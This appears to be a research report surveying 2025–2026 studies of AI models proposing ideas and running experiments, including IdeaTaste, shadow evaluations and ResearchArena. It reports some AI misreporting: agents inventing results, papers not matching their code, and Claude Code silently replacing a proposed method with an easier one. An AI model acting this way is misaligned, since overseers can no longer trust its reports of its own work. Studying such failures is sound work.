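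The model also had to choose an idea without trying anything first. Human researchers rarely work this way. Li and Chen traced eight real projects and found that in each one, a result or paper led the researchers to change one part of their idea. A model that produces poor first ideas might still do good research if it were given the results of trying them.

### Feeding the results back to the model

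In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the human researchers with software. A model proposes a batch of ideas in ordinary language. For each idea, a coding model writes up to ten versions of the necessary changes to a working program, and the system uses the first that fits into the program's code. It then runs the changed program on a GPU and returns the score.

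The model worked on two problems. The pre-training problem was to improve code that trains a small language model from scratch, and the post-training problem was to improve a method for teaching an existing small model to solve mathematics questions. The measures and time limits were fixed, so both were specified tasks, but the model could propose anything from a changed setting to a new training algorithm.

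The coding step worked much better than in 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a valid result for 90% of its own ideas in pre-training and 84% in post-training. When GPT-5 wrote the code for Sonnet's ideas, the rates were only 78% and 42%, so an idea's chance of producing a valid result still depended on which model implemented it.

The search ran for ten rounds, with 80 ideas per round in pre-training and 50 in post-training. After the first round, the model wrote half its ideas by combining earlier ones that had beaten the starting code. For the other half, it saw a sample of earlier ideas and had to propose something different. The share of ideas written by combining grew in later rounds. This is a form of evolutionary search, which builds new candidates from good earlier ones.

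In post-training, the accuracy of the small model rose from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment had reached 68.8%. In pre-training, the time to reach a fixed level of error fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

On the normalised scale, where the human result is 1, the search scored 1.03 in post-training and 0.48 in pre-training. The pre-training score overstates the search's progress, because the first minutes are the easiest to save. If every halving of the time counts equally, the score is 0.21. However, the human record came from a long public contest, and the search was optimised for the lowest error after 25 minutes rather than the shortest time.

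Regression to the mean applies to the 69.4% too. It is the highest of about 500 scores, each the best from its training run and all measured on the same questions, so a fresh test would probably give a somewhat lower figure. The student's score was also the best of many, so the 0.6-point lead means little, but the 21-point gain over the starting code is too large to be luck.

Feedback from earlier results improved the ideas. Si and colleagues compared the first three rounds of a search by GPT-5 with the same number of ideas written without any results, and the search did clearly better from the second round on. Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over the ten rounds, while GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early. Sonnet found its winning post-training method by the third round, by removing two parts of the standard algorithm and then tuning the settings.

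Most ideas did not help. In post-training, the average idea that ran successfully scored between 44% and 49%, depending on the model and the type of idea, compared with 48% for the untouched code. In pre-training, GPT-5's ideas for new algorithms gave much worse results on average than its changes to settings, but its best result came from a new algorithm. These results fit the earlier finding that model ideas tend to look better than they are. The search could include so many failed ideas because each test took little work, compared with 100 hours per idea in the earlier study.

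### Why reinforcement learning settled on simple ideas

Si and colleagues also tried to train a model to propose better ideas. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the answers with high rewards more likely. The model, Qwen3-30B, proposed 128 ideas at a time for pre-training and 256 for post-training. The reward was one divided by the error for pre-training ideas and the accuracy for post-training ideas, or zero if an idea's code failed.

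The average reward rose on both problems, going from 0.253 to 0.343 on the post-training problem. But the best idea in each batch did not improve.

By the end of the pre-training run, 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of the same two ideas, up from 51 at the start. One replaced a standard component of the network with a similar one, and the other averaged versions of the network saved over the course of training. The language model also wrote less reasoning before each idea as the run went on. Ideas that followed long reasoning had more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated.

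Much of this is due to the reward, which is 1 divided by the error, or 0 if the code crashes. The starting code has an error of 3.255, so an idea that changes almost nothing and always runs receives about 0.307. The best idea from the evolutionary search had an error of 3.141, which would receive 0.318, but only 0.159 on average if it crashed half the time. A model trained on average reward therefore learns to avoid crashes long before it learns to look for breakthroughs. Avoiding crashes may alone account for much of the measured improvement, since the average reward in pre-training rose from 0.194 to 0.246 and never reached the 0.307 that the unchanged code would receive.

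Si and colleagues briefly tried showing the model its earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, without clear gains. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, a training objective that gives extra weight to the highest rewards, so that one excellent answer can count for more than many safe ones. The method also chooses which earlier attempts to build on by the best result each one led to, rather than the average. This addresses the right problem, but it would still need code that works often enough for an ambitious idea to succeed at least once.

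Si and colleagues did not test whether the ideas they found also work on larger models or other data. Anyone who wanted to use the ideas in a real training run would have to check this first, and those checks take far more compute than the original search.

### Evidence from newer models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2025 study with people carrying out newer models' ideas. The closest evidence comes from two other studies. Kanke had agents carry out the ideas of late-2026 models, but included no human ideas for comparison. Zhong and colleagues compared newer models' proposals with human papers and found the largest shortfall in execution, but nobody carried out the proposals.

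In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) ran four model-generated ideas through a system of six agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth became a paper at a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Because agents did all the work, the three failures could be due to bad ideas or bad execution. The Stanford group had avoided this ambiguity by recruiting people to do the work.

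*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI-generated economics papers with human ones, rating ideas and execution separately. It attributed 29% of the difference in quality to execution and the rest to the ideas. The AI papers were closest to the human standard in routine work, such as checking a result under many alternative assumptions. This supports the view that models are worse at coming up with ideas than at carrying them out, at least in economics. But the split is based on ratings of finished papers, and it would be more convincing if human economists had also carried out some of the AI's ideas.

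## Comparisons between the directions models propose and those researchers pursue

Carrying out a research idea takes weeks of work or many hours of computing, and ratings of untested proposals poorly predict their results. Some researchers therefore compare models' proposals with papers later published in the field. Published papers show which of many possible projects people thought worth months of effort. The comparison covers the choice of direction and approach but not implementation, because nobody carries out the proposals.

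### How IdeaTaste scores a proposal

Zhong and colleagues collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four research areas: machine-learning systems (making models more efficient to train and run), code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. They had agents propose what to do next and compared the proposals with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026.

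Each agent had up to 20 steps to search the older papers' titles and abstracts, form a plan and write one proposal. Some agents chose freely within their area. Others received a topic, a list of the most common tasks and methods of 2025, or a topic plus access to earlier agents' proposals. The six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in all, and the main results come from groups of 300.

The benchmark measures agreement in citations and ideas. The citation score for two documents is the number of works they both cite, divided by the number that at least one of them cites. Two documents that each cite 20 works and have five in common score 5 ÷ 35, or about 14%.

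To compare ideas, a language model first reduces each abstract to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model compares every human paper with the five proposals most similar to it, and counts a part as matched if at least one of the five agrees on it. Rare kinds of agreement count for more:

weight of a part = −log₂(share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on that part)

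Among papers on machine-learning systems, 28% match another paper on the problem, so the problem has a weight of 1.8. The motivation has a weight of 1.2, the approach 4.6 and the plan 3.8. The type of contribution has almost no weight because nearly all papers match another on it.

One of the human papers, ReMoE, concerns models built from many sub-networks called experts, only a few of which work on each word. On a small device, most experts are kept in slow storage, so fetching them takes time. ReMoE retrains the router, the part that picks the experts, to reuse recent ones more often. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B proposed TopicRoute, which leaves the model unchanged and uses the prompt's topic to predict which experts to fetch early. TopicRoute matches ReMoE on the problem and the motivation but not on the approach or the plan, so it covers (1.8 + 1.2) ÷ (1.8 + 1.2 + 4.6 + 3.8), or about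 26%, of the human idea. Another proposal from the same model retrained only the router, as ReMoE does, and matched ReMoE on all four.

### What 18% of the human level means

The idea score for a group of proposals is the average coverage over all the human papers in an area. Zhong and colleagues also scored the 2026 papers against one another and called the result the human level, which averaged about 12% for ideas and 19% for citations. The agents averaged about 2% and 5%, or 18% and 26% of the human level. No group of proposals reached half the human level on either measure.

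The human level is not the score of a person doing the same task. Researchers who published in 2026 could read other work from that year, and one team may publish several related papers in a year. A researcher who had to write proposals in December 2025 from 20 searches of abstracts might also score well below 12%, but nobody has tested this.

The groups of papers and proposals also differ in size. A human paper in machine-learning systems could be matched with any of 5,187 other papers, but with only 300 proposals. The agents' shortfall was largest in the areas with the most papers and smallest in automated research, which has 1,136, as expected if group size affected the scores. Zhong and colleagues then enlarged two models' groups of proposals to equal the number of papers. The scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level, so the unequal sizes explain only part of the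 gap.

Memorisation could have inflated the models' scores, since four of them came out in 2026 and may have been trained on some of the papers. But those four reached only 14% of the human level on ideas, compared with 26% for the two older models.

### Whether the weakness lies in topics or approaches

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the directions a field works on far more easily than its concrete approaches. The table shows how often two models' proposals matched each part of a human paper, averaged over the four areas and four kinds of instruction.

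| Part of the idea | Matched by another 2026 paper | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24.3% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Motivation | 35.9% | 12.1% | 2.7% |
| Approach | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.1% | under 0.1% |

Both models matched problems much more often than approaches, but so did the human papers, because an approach is more specific. Relative to the human level, Llama 4 Scout did about as well on approaches (31%) as on problems (26%), while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse on approaches (5%) than on problems (8%) and much worse on plans. The evidence for a special weakness in approaches therefore comes only from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also rarely matched the human problems.

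A separate analysis of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in automated research provides stronger support. Zhong and colleagues compared equal numbers of agent proposals and human papers, labelling each document with its tasks and methods. Agents that had a topic and could read earlier proposals covered about 94% of the human papers' task labels and 91% of their method labels, counting common labels more heavily. They covered only half of the task-method pairings. However, the human papers contained 2,871 different pairings, each occurring only about twice on average, so a second group of human researchers would probably have missed many of them too.

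The agents covered the field's tasks this well only with help. Those that chose freely worked on 36 different tasks, compared with 200 in the human papers, and missed half of the human task labels. Nearly a quarter of their own task labels were for testing agents. Without help, the agents also appeared weak at choosing research directions.

*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the research question was fixed. The human researchers taught a model to choose between types of reasoning. A model trained to anticipate later papers proposed a focused design much like theirs, while a model without that training proposed a loose collection of popular techniques. This is a single example chosen as an illustration, but it suggests that training can improve how models choose an approach, at least as measured by agreement with human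 papers.

### Overlooked opportunities or weaker ideas

A proposal that resembles no 2026 paper might be a good idea that nobody has tried yet. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had 11 experienced reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. Half of the proposals matched a human paper, half of the papers matched a proposal, and the rest had no match. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

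| Rating | Matched papers | Matched proposals | Unmatched papers | Unmatched proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 50 | 39 | 49 | 38 |
| Feasibility | 74 | 66 | 76 | 61 |
| Expected success | 69 | 54 | 72 | 47 |

The proposals scored lower throughout, and reviewers thought the unmatched ones least likely to succeed. Zhong and colleagues infer that unmatched proposals are mostly weaker ideas. They also found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals in automated research repeated earlier literature less than the human papers did, so the unmatched proposals probably did not restate old ideas.

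The comparison between papers and proposals is not entirely fair. Reviewers saw the abstracts, and a finished paper's abstract usually reports that the method worked. The ReMoE abstract, for instance, reports a 26% increase in expert reuse. Reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, compared with 39% of the papers, which means many ratings were not really blind.

Comparing matched with unmatched proposals avoids most of these problems, because all came from agents and none had results. Unmatched proposals scored 7.6 points lower on expected success but only about one point lower overall. With 48 proposals in each group and two reviews of each, this is modest evidence that they were weaker. The scores also fit the ideation–execution gap, since the proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

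Models whose proposals matched more human ideas did not consistently receive higher ratings. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models and received the lowest ratings, perhaps because vague proposals are easier to match. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, but its overall score was close to that of the human papers (47 compared with 49), and it scored higher than they did on soundness, presentation and contribution. The review included only 16 proposals from each model, so the ranking could easily change in a larger sample.

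### The kinds of idea that models prefer

Each of a model's ideas can be reasonable even if the model keeps producing the same kind. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for such repetition by comparing 11,683 published papers with ideas from nine models. About half the papers came from machine-learning conferences and the rest from the journal *Nature Communications*.

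For each paper, a language model picked a handful of earlier works that had probably led to the paper's main idea. Each of the nine models received the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed its own idea. Another model then sorted the human and model ideas into seven categories by the gap they addressed and seven by how they addressed it.

The models proposed combining existing work far more often than researchers did. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from the claim that separate lines of work needed joining, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Synthesis was the main method in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the human ones. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence, the main verb was "integrate" in 34% of the ideas from two of the models and 2% of the human ones. It was "replace" in under 1% of the models' ideas and 9% of the human ones.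 ReMoE and TopicRoute differ similarly, since ReMoE changes a part of the network and TopicRoute adds a topic predictor beside it.

The models' ideas were rarely crude combinations. The sorting model flagged only 0.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as superficial, and rated them slightly more specific than the human ones. Combining known parts can also be good research, since most of the human experts' submissions on TasteVal did this. But many agents that all favored this approach would leave much of a field unexplored. Given the same earlier works, two models from different companies produced ideas more like each other's than like the human idea.

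The task may encourage this tendency. A model that receives six papers and an instruction to find gaps across them will naturally try to connect them, whereas a human researcher may have started from a failed experiment. Chen and colleagues tried other wordings of the instruction and got much the same result, but every version began with a list of papers. Giving two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts moved their ideas slightly further from the human pattern.

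More reasoning did not help either. Turning on reasoning mode raised the share of ideas about joining separate work from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On TasteVal, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.0 did better at higher reasoning settings. This may be because TasteVal supplies experimental results to reason about, while here the models had only the list of papers, so extra reasoning may have led them back to the most typical answer.

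### Better designs but not better questions in political economy

In SnyderBench, Hall and Myers compared models' proposals for studies of American politics with James Snyder's papers, with separate verdicts on design and question. Each model read summaries of 22 highly cited Snyder papers and then wrote 15 proposals.

GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the time. Older models often compared states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, although the two groups may differ in many other ways. Models released in 2026 looked for natural experiments, in which circumstances divide similar people or places almost at random. For example, a law might apply only to towns above a population limit, so a researcher can compare towns just above and just below it.

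杨 (2026) reports in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a Chinese news article on the results, that GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its comparisons on design. No OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons on the importance of the question, and only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder's papers on that criterion.

The choice of papers probably widened this difference. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, so the models could use methods that became standard later. The papers are also highly cited, so they tend to ask important questions. The published studies also had to use data that existed, whereas a proposal can assume data that nobody will be able to collect.

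These results bear on machine learning only indirectly. Political economists can't rerun an election, so good design in their field largely means finding a natural experiment in the historical record. Machine-learning researchers can change one thing, retrain the model and repeat the run with another random seed, and their main difficulty is deciding which runs are worth the computing time. A better training method also saves computing time that can be measured, while the importance of a question about politics depends largely on what scholars care about, and Hall and Myers's human graders disagreed about that. SnyderBench makes it more plausible that design can improve faster than the choice of questions, but we can't tell from it how large the difference is in machine learning.

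### Agreement as a measure of taste

Zhong and colleagues use "research taste" descriptively. A weak 2026 paper counts as much as a strong one because both record what a researcher chose to do. A high score means that an agent anticipated a field's choices, which is useful for forecasting, but it does not mean that its proposals are good.

A proposal can score well on this measure just by following fashion. If a famous laboratory reported a gain from training on short passages, forty groups might publish variations, and a single proposal along those lines could match many of their papers even if the gain was no larger than chance. A better method that nobody else had thought of would match none. Some of the people who wrote the human papers also used AI, so agreement with those papers may increasingly mean agreement with other models.

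Citations at least separate influential papers from ignored ones, though papers on fashionable topics attract citations too. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* describes models trained on 696,758 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with the more cited paper treated as the better one. *Proof of Time*, a benchmark that hides everything after a cutoff date, tests forecasts of citations, conference awards and researchers' later publications. *TastyBench* found that models poorly predicted how quickly papers gather citations, but its creators suspect that the measure is flawed. Another option is to compare models' judgments with those of experts. On safety proposals, Baig and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 agreed with researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers.

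The choice of models further limits what IdeaTaste shows, because none of the six was among the best available in late 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B are small or cheap, and Llama 4 Scout dates from April 2025. The agents also read only abstracts and ran no experiments, so they couldn't drop an idea after a quick test.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested leading models on a related task in biology. It gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision and scored their proposed next step against the laboratory's actual decision. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met about 41% of the criteria, compared with 18% for the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents interpreted past experiments well but seldom chose the laboratory's next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary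 knowledge. Stronger models might also do better on IdeaTaste, but its existing results can't be used to estimate by how much, because newer models matched fewer human ideas than older ones.

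## Whole research projects left to agents

Unlike the agents in IdeaTaste, an agent that runs a whole project has to work out whether a disappointing result came from a wrong idea, a test that was too weak or a bug in the code. Whole projects are the test most like ordinary research, but they are hard to grade because no program can score a paper reliably.

### How a shadow evaluation works

Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives the main question of a research paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer, and writes its own paper. The original authors, who have spent months on the same question, then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Because people supply the question, the method tests how well agents choose an approach, design experiments and implement them, but not how well they choose a research direction.

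The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The "Personas" question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as medical records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the data change in harmless ways, and that uses something specific to this kind of model.

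Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, credit for renting GPUs and full web access. It could delegate work to subagents, including a reviewer that read only the finished paper, and could send drafts to three outside AI review tools. People stepped in to work around a bug in the scaffold, add the sixth day and ask for a more readable rewrite.

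### Good engineering and two rejections

The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most technical problems themselves. When four rented machines kept crashing, for example, an agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. Most colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Both graders also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas.

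Even so, both papers were clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the Personas paper a 2, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper a 1. Both reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments and found the writing very hard to follow. Africa did find it interesting that a model could pick up the style of a misaligned model without starting to give harmful answers.

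### A hypothesis dropped after a small test

In the Personas run, the agent trained a model on text that showed one trait, such as cheerfulness, and subtracted the old weights from the new ones. Adding more or less of this difference back should make the model more or less cheerful. The agent's most ambitious hypothesis was that this would also affect behaviour the training text didn't cover.

An early test found no effect, and the agent dropped the hypothesis within the first ten hours. But the test was too weak to justify this. The agent had written the training texts itself or generated them with a model, and the collections were small. Africa thought these small collections largely explained why the agent failed to produce harmful behaviour, which is hard to produce even in good conditions. A larger and more varied collection would have helped show whether the hypothesis was false or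 the experiment too weak.

Instead, the agent spent its computing time confirming the negative result on larger models and a second model family, which didn't make the weak test any stronger. The agent had also planned about 42 hours of exploration with three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. Kirgis and colleagues required at least 48 hours before writing could begin, but a subagent could waive the rule by judging the exploration sufficient.

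The agent's own reviewer gave the first draft 3 out of 10. In response, the agent ran a fairer comparison with a rival method. The result overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent reported this honestly. On the added sixth day, it tried one new method in a nine-hour test, which clearly failed. The agent finished with almost two thirds of its model budget unspent.

The TabPFN agent made a different mistake by treating a few failures as proof that nothing similar could succeed. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector could gain anything from the model's internal signals, though it had more than 100 hours left to try something else. The agent was probably right to drop the signals it had tried, since Nguyen agreed from experience that they don't work.

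In about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the graders. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither used the criticism to rethink its project as a whole. Both projects were limited mainly by the choice of approach and the design of the experiments, while the implementation was good enough.

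This result differs sharply from the one on TasteVal, where Opus 4.8 had about the same final scores as the best human experts when it directed the experiments. On TasteVal, models see a score after each experiment, whereas these agents had to judge for themselves whether they were making progress. That probably explains a good part of the gap, since hiding the score on TasteVal seemed to make models less efficient.

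### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of two questions

To test whether the scaffold or the model caused these problems, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and reached a negative result. It did find a real dataset that had changed over time or between places, whereas Opus had relied mostly on artificial changes. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. Opus had underspent and GPT-5.6 Sol overspent, so poor planning doesn't seem to be specific to Opus or OpenClaw.

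Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions, but the scores were so low and the objections so specific that bias is unlikely to fully explain the poor results. The scaffold bug may have hurt the agent's performance somewhat, because it forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time.

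The lack of a human comparison is a bigger problem. The original authors had months and far more computing power, and nobody gave an outside researcher the same question and six days to answer it. Many good researchers might also have failed. The study is good evidence that these agents fell short of a conference standard, but it can't show how much worse they were than people under equal conditions.

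The team planned to repeat the test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. It doesn't seem to have published any results as of early December 2026, so the shadow evaluations cover only models from the first half of 2026 or shortly after. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation that will study topics including the prospects for AI that improves itself.

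### Peer review as a test of agents

Other groups have submitted agents' papers to conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. The best-known system is The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, which generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Its second version searches a tree of possible experiments and doesn't need a human-written code template. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance.

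That result alone doesn't show whether ideas or implementation held the other two papers back. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) cites an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist that found weak literature reviews and frequent experiment failures, so implementation was probably at least part of the problem.

Acceptance also depends heavily on luck. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Weak papers can therefore get in with enough attempts. If each paper from an AI system has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. A developer who announces only the accepted paper makes the system look much better than it is.

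The AI Scientist's developers did disclose all three submissions, but three is too few to estimate a success rate. One success in three attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The company Intology reported a more impressive acceptance for its system Zochi, at the main conference of ACL 2025, a leading venue for language research. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers. The acceptance shows that Zochi can produce such a paper with some help, but not how often. The success rate is similarly unclear from company reports of successful agent projects.

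### Four attempts with the failures included

Trehan and Chopra published all four of their attempts, including the three that failed. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to develop ideas and plan experiments, and Claude Code with 2025 models to write and run the code. They started from more than 135 papers and chose the final four ideas after asking the researchers who wrote the underlying papers about quality and feasibility, so people had some influence on the choice of direction.

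In all three failures, Claude Code replaced the proposed method with an easier one when it ran into problems. One project combined a model that predicts how an environment will change with a planner that searches through possible actions, and the two had to learn together. The run hit its time limits with 1% of the training steps complete. Claude Code then rewrote the training script to use a simpler, standard method, so the experiment no longer tested the original idea. Trehan and Chopra also blame poor judgment in experiment design for this failure, but implementation seems to have been the main limit in all three.

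The successful project studied whether variation among a model's answers can be used to detect attempts to get around its safety training, and explained why this method can fail. The paper was one of 48 that the Agents4Science 2025 conference accepted from 254 submissions. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers considered it a borderline accept. People had helped edit the draft and tone down its claims.

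A year later, Opus 4.8 completed the engineering work in both shadow evaluations, so implementation may have become less of an obstacle, but the projects were too different to measure the change.

### ResearchArena and the difference between a paper and its evidence

*Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that when an agent chooses its own question, a weak paper may be due to a poor idea, poor execution or both. To look for the cause, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked agents' papers against the agents' code and results in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* In their test, ResearchArena, they gave three agents brief guidelines and a broad topic, such as computer vision or operating systems. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each.

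An AI reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR 2025 (5.42). But this reviewer was poor at distinguishing accepted ICLR papers from rejected ones. It scored the accepted papers only 0.25 points higher on average, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points higher. When other AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points. Two members of the team then checked each paper by hand, and the team concluded that none of the 117 met the standard of a top conference.

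The table shows how many of each agent's papers had the main problems.

| Problem | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Experiments too limited | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Work carried out differs from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that experimental rigour was the main weakness. When Codex repeated eight topics on faster processors, its papers scored slightly lower (4.26 compared with 4.51). The researchers take this as evidence that experiment design was the limit, rather than computing power. That fits Codex, which reported its results accurately but often ran only small pilot studies. Kimi Code also failed to carry out what it had planned, and it invented results, which is a problem of honesty as much as skill.

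The agents chose their own questions, but the study provides little evidence of how well they chose. The human check did not cover novelty because novelty is so subjective. The AI reviewers rated novelty and significance higher than rigour, but language models are unreliable judges of new ideas.

### Station and the pull of easy questions

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) present Station, a system in which six agents choose what to investigate, describe their experiments in ordinary language and read one another's papers. A separate coding assistant wrote and ran all the experiments. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

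Du and Chung gave agents the research questions from three ICLR papers, without the answers or web access. They divided each paper's results into 10 to 12 findings and counted how many the agents rediscovered with supporting evidence. Station rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average. A team of agents in Codex rediscovered 15.4%, and the second version of The AI Scientist rediscovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model. Some models may have seen the oldest paper in training, but the other systems used the same models and found far less, so memory alone can't explain Station's lead.

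One paper examined whether a network that plays a box-pushing game forms plans despite having no built-in planner. Station's agents nearly always found signals inside the network that predicted its later moves. They were less successful at changing the plan by altering those signals, and recovered about 60% of the findings on this point. They also missed that the network plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The agents found the obvious measurements easier than the follow-up experiments needed to explain them.

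Station has two rules to keep agents from giving up too soon. A supervisor agent keeps every other agent on its chosen direction for at least 60 turns and refuses almost all requests to switch. Every 50 turns, each agent must also review its own work as an outside expert would. Without these rules, the share of findings recovered on the box-pushing question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the agents could waive the rule on exploration. A stricter scaffold might therefore correct some of the agents' poor judgment, though Station without the rules still did much better than the other systems.

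The agents did worst on a question about how networks remember and forget, recovering 41.9% of the original paper's findings. That paper explained how forgetting works, but the agents often tried to improve the networks' memory instead, probably because that gave them a score to work towards. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good.

One of the box-pushing paper's authors also rated 24 of the agents' proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, because those proposals focused on details that would reveal little about the main question. The ratings are one person's opinion of alternatives to their own work, but they agree with the other results. Choosing what to investigate within a question limited Station more than implementation did.

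The agents also made some discoveries in a task that had no paper to match. They studied how one model can pick up another's preference for cats by training on lists of numbers. Training only the early layers made the effect much stronger, and Du and Chung confirmed this for four other animals. The agents also found that the effect was strongest when the trainable add-on was medium-sized. Human researchers reported the same pattern at about that time, but later work found that it disappears with enough data and a suitable learning rate for each size.

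### Telecom tickets and the methods agents never tried

*Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026) gave agents a practical problem from the telecom company Nokia. When an engineer writes a ticket about a network fault, a search system should find earlier documents about the same problem. The task was specified, because the main measure was how often the first result was correct, but the agents could choose how to prepare the documents, create training data and design the model.

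The best agent-built system was right 34.3% of the time, compared with 38.0% for Nokia's best human-built system and 20.0% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. On a scale where the ordinary model scores 0 and Nokia's system scores 1, the agent-built system scored 0.79.

The human-built system used a language model to create extra training data and re-rank the search results. Earlier human work had also combined several models. The agents tried none of these techniques, even when their instructions described them. They kept adjusting a single model, often choosing new settings arbitrarily. For example, one agent raised the maximum document length from 256 to 384 tokens without checking how long the documents were.

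Running more experiments didn't solve this problem. The best result came from one agent after 17 experiments, while a team that ran 132 reached only 26.5%. The choice of approach therefore limited the final score. Implementation problems mostly took up people's time, because someone had to keep restarting or correcting agents that stopped early, repeated experiments or left processors underused.

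The setup may have encouraged this narrow search. Min and colleagues gave single agents a list of options for preparing documents and data to get them to look beyond standard settings, and the agents mostly switched between those options instead of writing new code. The work took ten weeks, compared with about ten months for the human system, but the agents started with data, code and tests that people had already built. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Cursor's Composer 2.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, and stronger models might have made better use of the same instructions.

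## What research groups report when people direct and agents implement

Researchers who use agents every day usually hand over a piece of work, look at the result and decide what to do next. They seldom leave an agent alone with a question for a week. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of this practice in their own research groups, and METR examined some of the evidence from inside. These accounts cover real research on the most advanced models, which no benchmark does. But nobody assigned the work at random, so they are better evidence of what people use agents for than of what agents could do.

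### How people and agents divide the work

Anthropic compares Claude's role to the stages of an employee's career. A new employee receives a fully described task, such as fixing an export button. A more experienced one receives a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide which problems the team should work on. Claude has reached roughly the middle stage, where it can work out the method for a goal that people still supply.

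In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two to three days. Claude designed the experiments as well as carrying them out. The problem suited it, though, because it could quickly check each explanation by seeing whether a job crashed or ran.

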